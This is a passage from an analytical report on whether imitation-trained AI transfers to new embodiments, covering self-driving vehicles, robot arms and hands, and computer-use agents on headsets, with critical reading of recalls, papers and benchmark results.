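Independent accounts come from short demonstration rides. Dickmann, an engineer with more than twenty years in driver assistance, rode in a Wayve Ford Mustang Mach-E near Stuttgart in December 2025. In an old town, the car made a 90-degree left turn past parked vehicles while a delivery van came the other way, which Dickmann thought required an accurate sense of the car's dimensions. There was no rain, snow or low sun that morning, and the human driver remained responsible throughout. Tech Brew (2025) describes a ride in Detroit during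 which the safety operator took over when a construction worker was directing traffic. Wayve had equipped both vehicles for testing, so neither ride shows how the software performs in a vehicle that is new to it.

Wayve's system wasn't trained purely by imitation either. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes an early prototype that learned to drive in a day by reinforcement learning (RL) from camera footage, with occasional corrections from a safety driver. ForkLog says the 2022 model used RL as well as thousands of hours of recorded driving. It is unknown how much imitation contributed to any of the transfers.

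### Waymo's robotaxi and Waabi's truck

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, changed both the vehicle and the sensors when it moved from the Jaguar I-PACE to a purpose-built vehicle called the Ojai. The Ojai has 42% fewer sensors, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. Waymo (2024) said in August 2024 that the new sensors had covered thousands of miles on roads and millions in simulation. It reused data from older hardware to reduce the new driving it needed. It expected to remove the human driver in "about half the time", but did not say how long this had taken before.

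Driverless operation of the Ojai began about eighteen months later, in February 2026, for employees and their guests. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced that members of the public were due to follow a few months later. Waymo (2026) says it reconfigures the sensors and generalises the AI to suit each vehicle, but it doesn't say how much new data this takes or how much of the training is imitation. The process looks like careful re-engineering with a large head start, which is quite different from a driver getting into an unfamiliar car and setting off.

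Faults in shared software can also carry over to the new vehicle. In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists both the fifth-generation system used in the Jaguar and the sixth-generation system used in the Ojai.

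Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, says it trained its software to drive the Peterbilt 579 and then installed it in the Volvo VNL Autonomous (Waabi, 2026). The two trucks differ in size, shape, sensors and control system. Waabi reports that the software drove the Volvo on highways and city streets from the first mile without human intervention, with no fine-tuning and no new data, real or simulated.

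If so, this was a proper zero-shot transfer to a held-out vehicle, unlike any of Wayve's or Waymo's transfers. But Waabi doesn't say how many miles the truck drove, how many trips it made or how smoothly it followed its lane, and the only outside comment it includes is from Volvo, its partner. The two trucks also do the same job on the same roads. Engineers from the two companies had to integrate the software with the Volvo, and presumably someone specified where the new sensors were and how to send commands to the new steering system. Even if the transfer needed no data, people may have supplied a good deal of knowledge about the truck.

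### Rear-wheel steering on the Cybertruck

Tesla's Cybertruck differs from the company's other cars in a way that matters to the steering formula. It was the first Tesla with rear-wheel steering and with drive-by-wire, which replaces mechanical linkages with electronic signals, as Notebookcheck notes. At low speeds, rear wheels on such a vehicle can turn the opposite way from the front ones to tighten the curve. If the rear angle is ε, the formula becomes

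tan δ + tan ε = L / R

An ordinary car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase and its front wheels turned 8 degrees follows a curve with a radius of about 20 metres. Turning the rear wheels 3 degrees the other way tightens the radius to about 14.5 metres, so software that ignored the rear wheels would cut the corner.

The Cybertruck did not initially have Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver assistance software, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches. In the first couple of weeks after Tesla released it for the truck, owners complained of something like the error above. Torque News reports that many said their trucks turned too tightly and had scraped a wheel against the kerb, or would have if they hadn't taken over. One owner described sudden steering corrections and blamed the drive-by-wire system. But these comments came from people who chose to respond to a complaint,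 and some were about faults unrelated to steering, such as running a red light.

Even if the owners were right about the tight turns, the planner may have chosen paths that suited an ordinary car's rear wheels, or the controller may have used the wrong model of the truck. An engineer could correct the controller's model without any machine learning.

Tesla's software for the truck later fell behind again. TParts' *Tesla FSD v14.1 Update*, a parts seller's blog, says the company left the Cybertruck out of the initial release of version 14.1 in October 2025. According to the blog, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained that the network had trained on cars that steer with their front wheels and had to learn how the truck behaves. That would be good evidence that a change in steering can make a driving network fail, but the blog is a second-hand source, and companies also delay software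 because they have other priorities. Tesla did eventually make the transfer work well enough to sell, and its *Cybertruck Frequently Asked Questions* lists city-street steering, lane changes and automatic parking among the truck's features. According to Reuters, Tesla had switched some years earlier to a single network that takes in sensor data and drives the car, but such a network can learn by imitation, by RL or by both.

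### A pickup towed at an angle

Self-driving software can also have trouble with a strange vehicle that someone else is operating. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared center turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a Waymo car came up behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

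According to the recall report Waymo filed in February 2024, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup's rearmost axle was steered sharply to one side, so the pickup stayed at a constant angle to the tow truck instead of following in its tracks. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says the software incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion because of this "persistent orientation mismatch".

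Neither document gives the motion the software predicted. A plausible guess is that it expected the pickup to swing back into line, as an ordinary trailer would. When a truck drives straight ahead, a trailer that starts at a small angle φ₀ has an angle of roughly

φ₀ · e^(−s/L)

after s metres, where L is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's wheels. If L is 4 metres, an angle of 20 degrees shrinks to 1 degree within 12 metres. But if the trailer's wheels are themselves turned by 20 degrees, the trailer settles at 20 degrees and stays there. A car that expected the pickup to straighten would also expect its own lane to clear.

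On this reading, the evidence the software needed was visible, because the pickup had presumably been travelling at the same angle for some time. A predictor that adapted to what it observed could have predicted that the angle would continue. The second collision is more telling, because the first car's experience evidently didn't help the second avoid the same pickup. Instead, Waymo's engineers revised the software, began installing the new version nine days later and had updated all 444 affected systems by 12 January 2024. Waymo hasn't explained whether they retrained the predictor, added a rule or did something else.

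Waymo's more recent recalls mostly involve rules and road conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a December 2025 recall of software that would stop for a school bus, a common vehicle in the United States, and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

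In July 2026 Waymo recalled its fifth-generation system because cars could enter closed motorway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two more recalls in November, one for closed motorway lanes and one for junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The junction recall arose from a case in which a car was following an officer's directions when something blocked its view of the officer.

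These cases suggest that an unusual combination of familiar things, such as a pickup, a tow truck and a turned wheel, can be harder for a driving system than a new model of car, which the company has time to prepare for. They don't show how often strange vehicles confuse Waymo's cars, because recalls cover only the faults that led to a filing. Such failures may be very rare, since the fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026.

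### Vehicles that share less with a car

All the transfers described here were between road vehicles that steer with wheels and obey the same traffic laws. An ordinary car has to face roughly where it is going, so its path largely determines which way it points. The van with four independently turning wheels could follow the same path facing forwards, sideways or anywhere in between, so its planner has to choose a direction to face at every moment, and no car log contains an example of that choice. Engineers could still write a controller from the van's specification, but it would need that direction as an input.

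Moving the software to a small passenger aircraft flying low over a city would remove more of what it relies on. The aircraft has no lanes or kerbs to follow, and its path must specify height as well as position on the map. Slowing down is also no longer a safe response to uncertainty. A car can usually brake when its software can't interpret something, as drivers in the logs often do, but an aircraft that relies on its wings for lift will fall if it gets too slow.

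The companies also had people who could already drive the new vehicle. Anyone who drives a car can soon manage a van, so Wayve could collect its 100 hours of driving and put a safety driver behind the wheel. A truck driver can likewise move from a Peterbilt to a Volvo. If nobody could yet operate a vehicle, no one could record the first hour of training data or take over when the software made a mistake.

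## Robot bodies missing from the demonstrations

A driving planner can output the same curve for any road vehicle, and a controller then steers the vehicle along it. With robot arms, developers often train one network to turn camera images directly into joint commands, so that network must handle every difference between arms.

Many of these networks are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images, the robot's current joint positions and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and output motor commands. *MotorMind* (2026) explains that developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text, and adapt it to produce low-level actions. The model learns these actions mostly by imitating recordings of robots. Most of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, for example with a joystick. According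 to *MotorMind*, the range of robot actions in these recordings still limits what VLAs can do, and a new body commonly needs new demonstrations and fine-tuning.

### Seven numbers on two different arms

Suppose a VLA outputs seven numbers, six for the joint angles of a six-jointed arm and one for the opening of its gripper. If an engineer sends the same numbers to the joints of a seven-jointed arm, the number that controlled the gripper turns the wrist instead.

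Two arms with the same joints can also move differently. Take a flat arm with two segments of lengths a and b. If the shoulder is at angle θ₁ and the elbow bends by a further θ₂, the hand is at

x = a cos θ₁ + b cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = a sin θ₁ + b sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

When a robot arm with two 40 cm segments has its shoulder at 30° and its elbow at 60°, its hand is 34.6 cm out from the shoulder and 60 cm above it. On an arm with segments of 50 cm and 30 cm, the same angles put the hand 10 cm from that point, which is enough to miss a cup. The second arm needs angles of about 37.5° and 62.2° to reach the original point, and recordings from the first arm don't contain that correction.

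One solution is to have the network output the gripper's position and orientation, and have other software calculate the joint angles. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports training a model this way on a six-jointed UR3 arm and then running it on a seven-jointed Flexiv. Average success on six tasks barely changed, from 63.9% to 62.2%.

This approach works less well if the new robot has a hand instead of a gripper, because one position and orientation can't specify what five fingers should do. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026), whose method reuses one robot's recordings on another, lists this as a limitation. Both robots must accept the same kind of gripper command, so moving between a gripper and a dexterous hand would require some sort of translator.

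A new gripper also looks different, and it fills much of the view from a camera on the robot's wrist. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) cover the gripper with a mask in those images. They report that a vision-language-action (VLA) model trained with one type of gripper then worked on another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand, without demonstrations on any of them.

### What "unseen" means

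Robotics papers often describe such results as zero-shot, but *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that the claim depends on what the researchers held out of training. V-JEPA 2-AC, a model in that survey, worked in new surroundings without any data from them, but on a type of robot it had trained on. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), the researchers kept the GR-1 humanoid out of one stage of training, then fine-tuned their model on GR-1 recordings before testing it on that robot.

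It can be unclear whether a robot is new to the model. *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) took models trained on a Franka Panda arm and tested them in simulation on an xArm7, which it describes as unseen. Two existing VLAs succeeded on 61% and 69% of one group of tasks. But *CEI* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings, is heavily skewed towards Franka and xArm robots. A VLA trained on that collection could have seen an xArm before the test.

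### A known robot with a new task

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report*, give their VLA a description of the robot it controls. The description comes from the robot's URDF, a standard file that lists the robot's rigid parts, joints and joint axes. Different files can use different axes for physically equivalent joints, so the team rewrote them all to follow one convention. The VLA represents an action as the future positions and orientations of the robot's parts, along with its joint values. The team trained it on about 10,000 hours of recordings from real robots, simulations and human hands, covering 15 kinds of body.

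In the test, the network had to perform five tasks on a Piper-X robot arm, but all the demonstrations of those tasks came from a related arm, the Piper. The network's average score was 63.3%, compared with 27.6% for π0 and 17.4% for π0.5, two vision-language-action models from Physical Intelligence.

HoloBrain-0.5 had already trained on the Piper-X with other tasks, so only the combination of these five tasks with this arm was new. The comparison was also uneven because π0 and π0.5 received no direct signal of which arm they were controlling, and the two arms have the same cameras and number of joint readings. Labelling the arm might have helped them.

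The scores give partial credit for progress, so a robot that positions a phone stand and picks up the phone but never puts it down gets 60%. About half of HoloBrain's lead over π0 comes from putting objects in a basket, where HoloBrain scored 91.5% and π0 scored 2%. On the other four tasks, HoloBrain averaged 56% and π0 averaged 34%. Lin and colleagues don't report how many attempts each robot made, but closing a laptop could only succeed or fail, and the three scores for that task would fit 8, 4 and 2 successes out of 15.

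HoloBrain-0.5 has no memory of earlier images. It can use a correct description of an arm, but unlike the drone controller in RAPTOR, it can't adapt based on how the arm responded to earlier commands.

### A new robot with a few demonstrations

In *Latent Policy Steering*, Wang, Verghese and Schneider (2026) removed every Franka arm from their pretraining data. They then pretrained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, on about 55 hours of recordings from nine other kinds of body, including human hands. The model received optical flow instead of motor commands. Optical flow describes how each part of the image moves between frames, and a cup moves through the picture in much the same way whether a hand or a gripper lifts it.

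They then fine-tuned the world model on 50 Franka demonstrations, this time using the robot's own commands. During operation, a separate imitation policy generates several plans, and the world model predicts where each one leads. A third network uses these predictions to score the plans, giving higher scores to those expected to succeed and stay close to the demonstrations.

The team tested this on one real Franka, with 20 trials on each of four tasks.

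| Imitation policy | Successes alone | Successes with the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, trained only on the Franka demonstrations | 37 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Pi0.5 (another spelling of π0.5), fine-tuned on the Franka demonstrations | 55 of 80 | 64 of 80 |

These are relative gains of 62% and 16%, although the second appears as 14% in the abstract. In simulation, the gains were 16% and 8%. On the real robot, chance could plausibly explain the improvement for Pi0.5 but not the larger one for Diffusion Policy.

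Experience with other bodies seems to account for most of the larger gain. When the world model had trained only on the Franka demonstrations, Diffusion Policy succeeded 42 times, so 18 of the 23 extra successes came with the pretraining. However, some of the human video showed people playing with the same objects in the same laboratory, so the pretraining also made the scene more familiar. The Diffusion Policy results test a new body better than the Pi0.5 results do, because Pi0.5 was itself pretrained on various robots, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether these included a Franka.

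The main limitation is that someone has to be able to operate the new robot well enough to record the 50 demonstrations. The method then learns the robot's commands through weight updates. *Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) depends even more on the new robot's own data. Its system uses observations of one robot to infer what the scene should look like next, then plans movements for a different robot to get there. It doesn't have to match the two robots' actions, but the real-world version learned to control a Franka robot from thousands of recordings that people collected by teleoperation.

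HoloBrain-0.5 was also tested on the Unitree G1 humanoid, a robot missing from its pretraining. After training on the same limited set of G1 demonstrations, HoloBrain-0.5 averaged 70.2% on three tasks and π0.5 averaged 11.0%. Separate software coordinated the G1's whole-body movements. On the hardest task, handing a bag of clothes to a person, HoloBrain-0.5 scored 27.7% and π0.5 scored zero.

HoloBrain-0.5 was developed by a company, Horizon Robotics, and its report gives much more detail than most announcements about self-driving cars. But the developers, like Wang and colleagues, set up and ran the rival models themselves. Physical Intelligence has since released π0.7, so these scores for π0 and π0.5 are weak evidence of how its newest model would perform.

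### A new hand known only from its geometry

For a robot hand that nobody has operated, *KITE* (Wang, Jin and Fang, 2026) uses the hand's design file in place of demonstrations. It does this by separating what should touch the object from how the hand moves to touch it.

One network learns by imitation from a source robot to predict the intended contacts, which are the points where the robot should touch the object and the direction its surface should face at each point. A second network, the decoder, converts those contacts into joint positions for a particular hand. To make training examples for the decoder, a program puts a model of the hand into random poses, picks points on its surface and calculates where they are. Each example shows which joint positions put those parts of the hand in those places. The program can make as many examples as needed without anyone operating the hand.

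In simulation, the team tested KITE with six robots, including a two-fingered gripper and a five-fingered hand. The tasks were placing objects in a bin, pressing keys, pumping a bottle and turning a nut. KITE averaged 86.4% across 12 combinations of task and new robot, with 300 trials for each. The strongest baseline, SPIDER, averaged 53.3% on the ten combinations it could attempt, and KITE's average on those ten works out at about 84%. Ordinary policies given a description of the robot's structure mostly failed, but they had demonstrations from only one robot, so they had little chance to learn how to use the description.

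In most of these tests, the decoder had already trained on the new hand's geometry. In a stricter test, the team left the five-fingered Wuji hand out of the decoder's training and added it later. This took ten hours of training on one graphics card, with no change to the imitation-trained network. The Wuji hand then placed objects successfully in 80% of trials, compared with 82% when it had been included from the start.

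The only new robot in the physical tests was a Wuji hand, which succeeded in 29 of 40 trials, with no baseline for comparison. Wang and colleagues note that the geometry leaves out soft pads, slack tendons and coupled cables. KITE also assumes that the new hand can make the same contacts as the source robot, and it doesn't produce strategies better suited to the new hand.

Wu and colleagues found a similar limit. Their method, CEI, uses design files to convert demonstrations from a gripper into demonstrations for other arms and hands. In simulation, they replayed the converted movements on 16 combinations of arm and hand. The robots opened a drawer in 78% to 100% of trials but stacked one cube on another in 0% to 57%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to slipping and other physical disturbances, which matter more when a robot has to keep hold of something.

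### Human videos with a robot drawn in

In *EmbodiSwap for Zero-Shot Robot Imitation Learning*, Dessalene, Mantripragada and colleagues (2025) use videos of people using their hands as demonstrations. Their software tracks a hand, erases the person, fills in the background and draws a robot gripper where the hand was. A fixed rule matches the palm's position and direction to the gripper's. A network then learns from the altered pictures to predict where the gripper should go next.

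They tested the result on one real arm, a UR10, in a laboratory that looked quite different from the kitchens in most of the videos. It succeeded in 70 of 85 trials of opening, closing, pouring, placing and cutting. A version of π0 fine-tuned on 30 laboratory demonstrations of each action succeeded in 15. Another version, trained on the altered videos instead, succeeded in 24 (though its figures for the five actions add up to 22).

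The baselines were fairly weak, and Dessalene and colleagues acknowledge that 30 demonstrations appear to be too few for π0. The tasks were also narrower than their names suggest. Each action had a separately trained network, and the videos began with the object already in the person's hand, so the networks didn't learn to pick things up.

In some failures, the network commanded a gripper movement that took the arm's joints into a singularity, a position from which an arm can't move its gripper in every direction, and the robot shut down. People's arms bend differently, so the human videos didn't show this problem. A network that outputs only gripper positions can't represent it either, and Dessalene and colleagues suggest predicting joint positions instead.

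### Generalising or engineering the novelty away

All four methods use a description of the new body, or an intermediate representation that means the same thing on every body, so that the imitation-trained network has less of the new body to deal with.

| Method | Information about the new robot | What stays the same across bodies |
|---|---|---|
| HoloBrain-0.5 | Its URDF, calibrated cameras and recordings of other tasks | The format for describing a robot's parts and where they should go |
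| Latent Policy Steering | 50 demonstrations | How objects move through the picture |
| KITE | Its geometry | Where a robot should touch the object |
| EmbodiSwap | A model of the gripper and a rule for matching it to a hand | How the gripper moves through space |

KITE's design arguably removes the novelty from the learned network's task. The network, which learned from demonstrations, receives the object's shape and its own previous prediction, but no information about which hand is doing the work. Another part of the system handles a new hand, just as a driving planner leaves a new steering ratio to another part of its system. People also chose the representation in advance, which limits the kinds of new body the system can use. For example, a machine that moves objects with jets of air would make no contacts for KITE to predict.

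The case for calling it generalisation is that the whole system does something nobody demonstrated. The Wuji hand used different combinations of fingers for different objects, although all its demonstrations came from a two-fingered gripper and nobody specified which fingers to use. Any new machine will also have a design file, which can be used even if nobody has operated the machine before. Generalising always means finding ways the new case resembles old ones, and it may not matter much whether engineers or a training algorithm found them.

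KITE shows that a company can sometimes use a new robot hand without demonstrations. I give the second argument less weight here because KITE handles the new hand mostly through another kind of training, and this report asks whether a system trained by imitation can handle it. HoloBrain-0.5 is more relevant because one network has to process the robot's description and choose the action. A stronger test would give that network the description of a robot it had never trained on, with no demonstrations. The HoloBrain-0.5 report doesn't include that test for the G1.

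A shared representation also won't help if the old demonstrations never use the part of it that the new machine needs. Car logs, for example, contain no sideways movement.

### Practising on simulated humanoids

In *H-Zero*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used no demonstrations. They used RL to train one controller on several simulated humanoid robots at once, rewarding it for walking at the commanded speed and keeping its balance. They then tested it on robots it hadn't trained on, measuring how much of the allotted time it kept going.

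Training on a greater variety of robots helped a great deal. A controller trained on one humanoid lasted an average of 20% of the allotted time in tests on other robots, while one trained on three humanoids and a four-legged robot standing upright averaged 81%. The second controller's results varied widely between robots. It lasted the full time on a newer version of one of its training robots but only 17% of the time on another humanoid, the PND Adam.

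Further practice fixed most of this. After 2,000 rounds of training on the simulated Adam, a pretrained controller earned the same reward as one trained from scratch for 50,000 rounds. The team reports that adapting to a new robot takes less than 30 minutes. Like fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, this practice updates the controller's weights, but it doesn't require anyone who already knows how to make the robot walk.

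The controller did worse when it received a description of the body, such as masses and limb lengths, during operation. It averaged 41% on the test robots with the description and 54% without it. These controllers had trained on only three humanoids, whose measurements formed three separate groups. A network can use such measurements to recognise each robot without learning what they mean, which doesn't help it with a fourth robot. A description did help the controllers for irregular drones, so the problem may be too few bodies in training.

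The team also ran H-Zero on real humanoids, but published pictures and descriptions of the results without success rates. Before fine-tuning, the controller could make several unfamiliar robots walk, but their movements were jittery and they drifted from the commanded speed. Fine-tuning made them steadier. These tests show that the transfer is possible, but they are weaker evidence than the measured results in simulation.

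H-Zero's RL training needs a simulator for each new robot, and people set parts of the reward, such as the normal standing height, for each robot separately. People also matched each robot's joints to a common list, so the controller didn't have to discover which command moved which joint. Walking suits RL better than towel folding because a program can easily score speed and balance.

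## Mixed-reality headsets and other unfamiliar computer interfaces

A new robot body usually changes the commands a controller has to send, but nearly every program on an ordinary computer accepts the same clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. A computer-use agent, which is software that operates a computer on someone's behalf, can therefore send valid commands to a program it has never encountered, though it still has to find out what they do there. A mixed-reality headset, like a new robot body, changes the commands, because the wearer controls it with eyes and hands instead of a mouse.

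### Screenshots, clicks and practice

A computer-use agent receives a task and a picture of the screen. It writes an action, such as a click at a certain pixel, other software carries out the click, and the agent gets a new picture. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write this choice as

aₜ ~ π(· | q, hₜ)

where q is the task and hₜ is the history of screens and actions so far. The history lets an agent adapt in context, for example by trying another button when the first did nothing. The history has limits, though. Their agent keeps the text of its session but discards the ten oldest screenshots whenever it has collected twenty.

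Agents learn only part of this skill by copying people. According to Aggarwal and Welleck, agents two years ago struggled to click precisely and often relied on other software to mark the buttons. One remedy was to have programs report the name and position of everything on the screen, which gave developers screenshots labelled with the right coordinates without anyone having to demonstrate a click. Developers then trained agents by reinforcement learning (RL) on automatically generated tasks, with a program checking the results. Recorded sessions of computer use still help, mainly because training on them produces a competent agent from which to start RL.

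Commercial developers disclose much less about their mix of imitation and practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, credits pre-training and RL in general terms and mentions targeted training for professional environments. It doesn't list the programs Astra practised on or separate the effects of imitation and practice. If such an agent can handle an unfamiliar program, we can't attribute that to imitation alone.

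### Resizing a window and pinning it to a wall

Suppose the agent has to widen a virtual window from 1 metre to 1.4 metres and pin it to the living-room wall. On many headsets, the wearer selects an object by looking at it and pinching finger and thumb together. *A Hands-free Spatial Selection and Interaction Technique using Gaze and Blink Input* (2025) names the Apple Vision Pro as the most prominent example. In the version that *SIAgent* (2026) tested, the wearer picks up an object by pinching for more than half a second, and the object follows the hand until the pinch ends.

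| Step | What carries over from a desktop | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Find the corner of the window | Windows have corners, and dragging a corner changes the size | The corner moves across the picture whenever the head turns |
| Take hold of it | Point at something, then press | The eyes point and the fingers press, for long enough to count |
| Widen the window | Drag outwards and watch the size | The hand moves in metres, and the window may move further than the hand |
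| Move it to the wall | Drag it to the right place | The right place has a depth as well as a height and a width |
| Pin it and check | Look for a sign that the command worked | The window may look pinned until the wearer moves |

Suppose a headset's picture is 1,000 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees. A corner straight ahead is at pixel 500, but if the head turns 10 degrees to the right, the corner moves to about pixel 412. An agent using a desktop can usually find a button again by remembering where it was on the screen, but an agent using a headset has to remember where it was in the room.

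When a headset is controlled by gaze, people look at things to see them as well as to select them. In *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (2026), 69 people made errors on 19.1% of trials when pointing with their eyes and 1.8% when pointing with a hand. Software that feeds an artificial gaze to the headset can hold it perfectly steady, but an AI trained to imitate recordings of people would also have to work out which of their glances were commands.

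How far the hand must move to widen the window depends on how the headset converts hand movement into window movement. If the hand is half a metre from the eyes and the corner is 2 metres away, some software might keep the hand and the corner in line with the eyes, so that the corner moves four times as far as the hand. Widening the window by 40 centimetres would then take 10 centimetres of hand movement. Other software might move the corner only as far as the hand, so the same change would take 40 centimetres. An agent could find out which applies by moving its hand 2 centimetres and seeing how much the window grows, much as the drone controller in RAPTOR works out how strong an aircraft's motors are.

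Depth is harder to judge from one flat picture. A window 1 metre wide at a distance of 2 metres looks exactly as wide as one of 1.5 metres at a distance of 3. To check whether a window has reached a wall 3 metres away, the agent can move the head 20 centimetres sideways. A window that has stopped at 2 metres shifts by 5.7 degrees and the wall by only 3.8, so the window appears to move across the wall. A headset that gives the agent a separate picture for each eye provides the same information without the movement. People make these head movements without thinking, and desktop recordings contain nothing equivalent.

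A headset may also provide no list of what can be selected. *Grounded GUI Understanding for Vision-Based Spatial Intelligent Agent* (2024) explains that methods for finding the controls in phone apps typically learn from large sets of labelled screens, with fixed categories such as buttons. In a headset, almost any object in view might be a control, so the paper's system uses the scene's context to predict which objects respond.

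### Ordinary programs and long tasks

A clean test of a desktop agent would keep certain programs or websites out of its training and then ask it to use them. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial agent unless its developer discloses what it was trained on. They could instead rearrange the menus of a well-known program. However, the main current benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, runs its own copies of websites partly to keep their layouts the same between tests.

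That benchmark has 108 tasks, such as filing an expenses claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The tasks use common programs such as LibreOffice and Chrome, specialist programs for music or engineering, and 31 websites built for the test. They have an average of about 27 checkpoints each. An agent gets partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, but a task counts as completed only if the agent passes them all.

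| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| **All 108 tasks, June 2026 version** | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| **Offline tasks only, August 2026 version** | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not given | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 65.7% |

The newer scores come from OpenAI and cover only the tasks that work without an internet connection, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. Partial credit is also a poor guide to how many tasks an agent completes. Opus 4.8 earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed to complete. If each task had 27 checkpoints and an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each one, it would complete only a quarter of its tasks.

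The agents failed mostly because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it, rather than because they had trouble working the controls. On the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes, Opus 4.8 scores 83.5%. Agents can evidently use ordinary software, but that is weak evidence of how they would learn an interface unlike it.

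Agents earn some of their OSWorld 2.0 score without using the visible interface. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort writing code, editing files directly and calling programs' internal commands, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between such methods and the visible screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent both kinds of action on the same tasks. A high score on OSWorld 2.0 therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have completed the tasks by clicking alone.

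### Software written for the test

Newly written software comes closer to a held-out test, since no agent can have been trained on it. Aggarwal and Welleck wrote four programs for their competition entries, each of which displays a scene or a video and provides controls for acting on it. One shows a first-person view of a building, with buttons for moving, turning and looking up or down. They gave the programs to an agent running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, which had not been trained for the competitions.

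The agent came sixth in a contest to follow spoken-style directions through a building, finishing within 3 metres of the target in 87.3% of attempts, compared with 90.7% for the best entry. It came third in a contest where it had to ask a guide for directions and second in one for picking out objects in videos. It won the fourth contest, where it had to explore a 3D scan of a room and mark the part someone would touch to do a task, such as a drawer handle. It scored 25.9 out of 100 on the stricter of two measures, and the runner-up on that measure scored 21.5.

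An agent trained largely on flat screens can therefore move through a three-dimensional scene, though still with poor precision. Results were worse on an earlier benchmark, *SpatialWorld* (2026), which gave off-the-shelf models household, driving and other tasks in simulated 3D worlds. The best model, GPT-5, succeeded on 17.4% of them. The tasks were different and GPT-5 is from 2025, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to better models.

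But the four programs removed much of what makes a headset unfamiliar. The agent moved by pressing buttons and typing, it received instructions for each program, and the scene paused between its actions. The programs also contained specialised networks that turned a click into the outline of an object. Arrow buttons for moving through a scene resemble those in many games and map viewers, so the agent may have needed only to interpolate between familiar examples.

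### Controls that don't wait

Aggarwal and Welleck think the main remaining difference between a screen and the physical world is time. In OSWorld 2.0, for example, a travel website has a pop-up advertisement that keeps moving. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, but by the time it clicks, the button has moved.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) measures this problem on 100 small games built by coding agents. In one, the agent has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys drift and rotate in three dimensions. Each game can run at normal speed, run slowly, or pause while the agent thinks, so researchers can separate the agent's slowness from other difficulties. About half the games also require the agent to explore the controls or work out how they behave.

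| Condition at the highest difficulty | Games GPT-6 Astra passed |
|---|---|
| Natural speed | 9% |
| Slowed 64 times | 57% |
| Paused while Astra thinks | 75% |
| Natural speed, with permission to write and run code | 31% |

These agents often take more than ten seconds to choose an action. If a key moves at 50 pixels a second, a click aimed at where it was ten seconds ago misses it by 500 pixels. If the key moves 64 times slower, it travels about 8 pixels in that time, and the click may still hit it. Longer thought hardly helped at natural speed, where Astra's score rose from 8% at its lowest tested effort to 9% at its highest.

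The paused result shows that Astra can operate most of these interfaces when they pause while it responds, including some it had to explore. This is better evidence of coping with new software than OSWorld 2.0, although the games build on existing puzzles and demonstrations. Astra's training also included RL. Aggarwal and Welleck still identify unfamiliar interfaces and reasoning about time as further sources of difficulty. Slow responses would also matter on a headset, because a window that glides after release or a menu that follows the wearer's head won't stay still for ten seconds.

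### Agents inside virtual reality

Researchers have tested agents more in virtual reality (VR), where the headset replaces the whole view with computer graphics, than in mixed reality. In *VRScout*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an agent purely by imitation. They recorded one person playing three commercial games on a Meta Quest 3 for 3.5 hours each. The network learned to predict the next head and hand movements from the picture, in chunks of several actions like the robot policies described earlier. Software emulating a headset and two hand controllers then sent the predictions to the game, which needed no modification.

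With one hour of recordings, the agent couldn't perform correct actions. With two hours it began to hit the right blocks in Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, and with 3.5 hours it cleared an expert-level song. It did less well at the other two games. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the human player, who was a beginner at one of them. The network kept up with the game at 60 frames a second on a powerful graphics card, so speed was not the obstacle it was for Astra.

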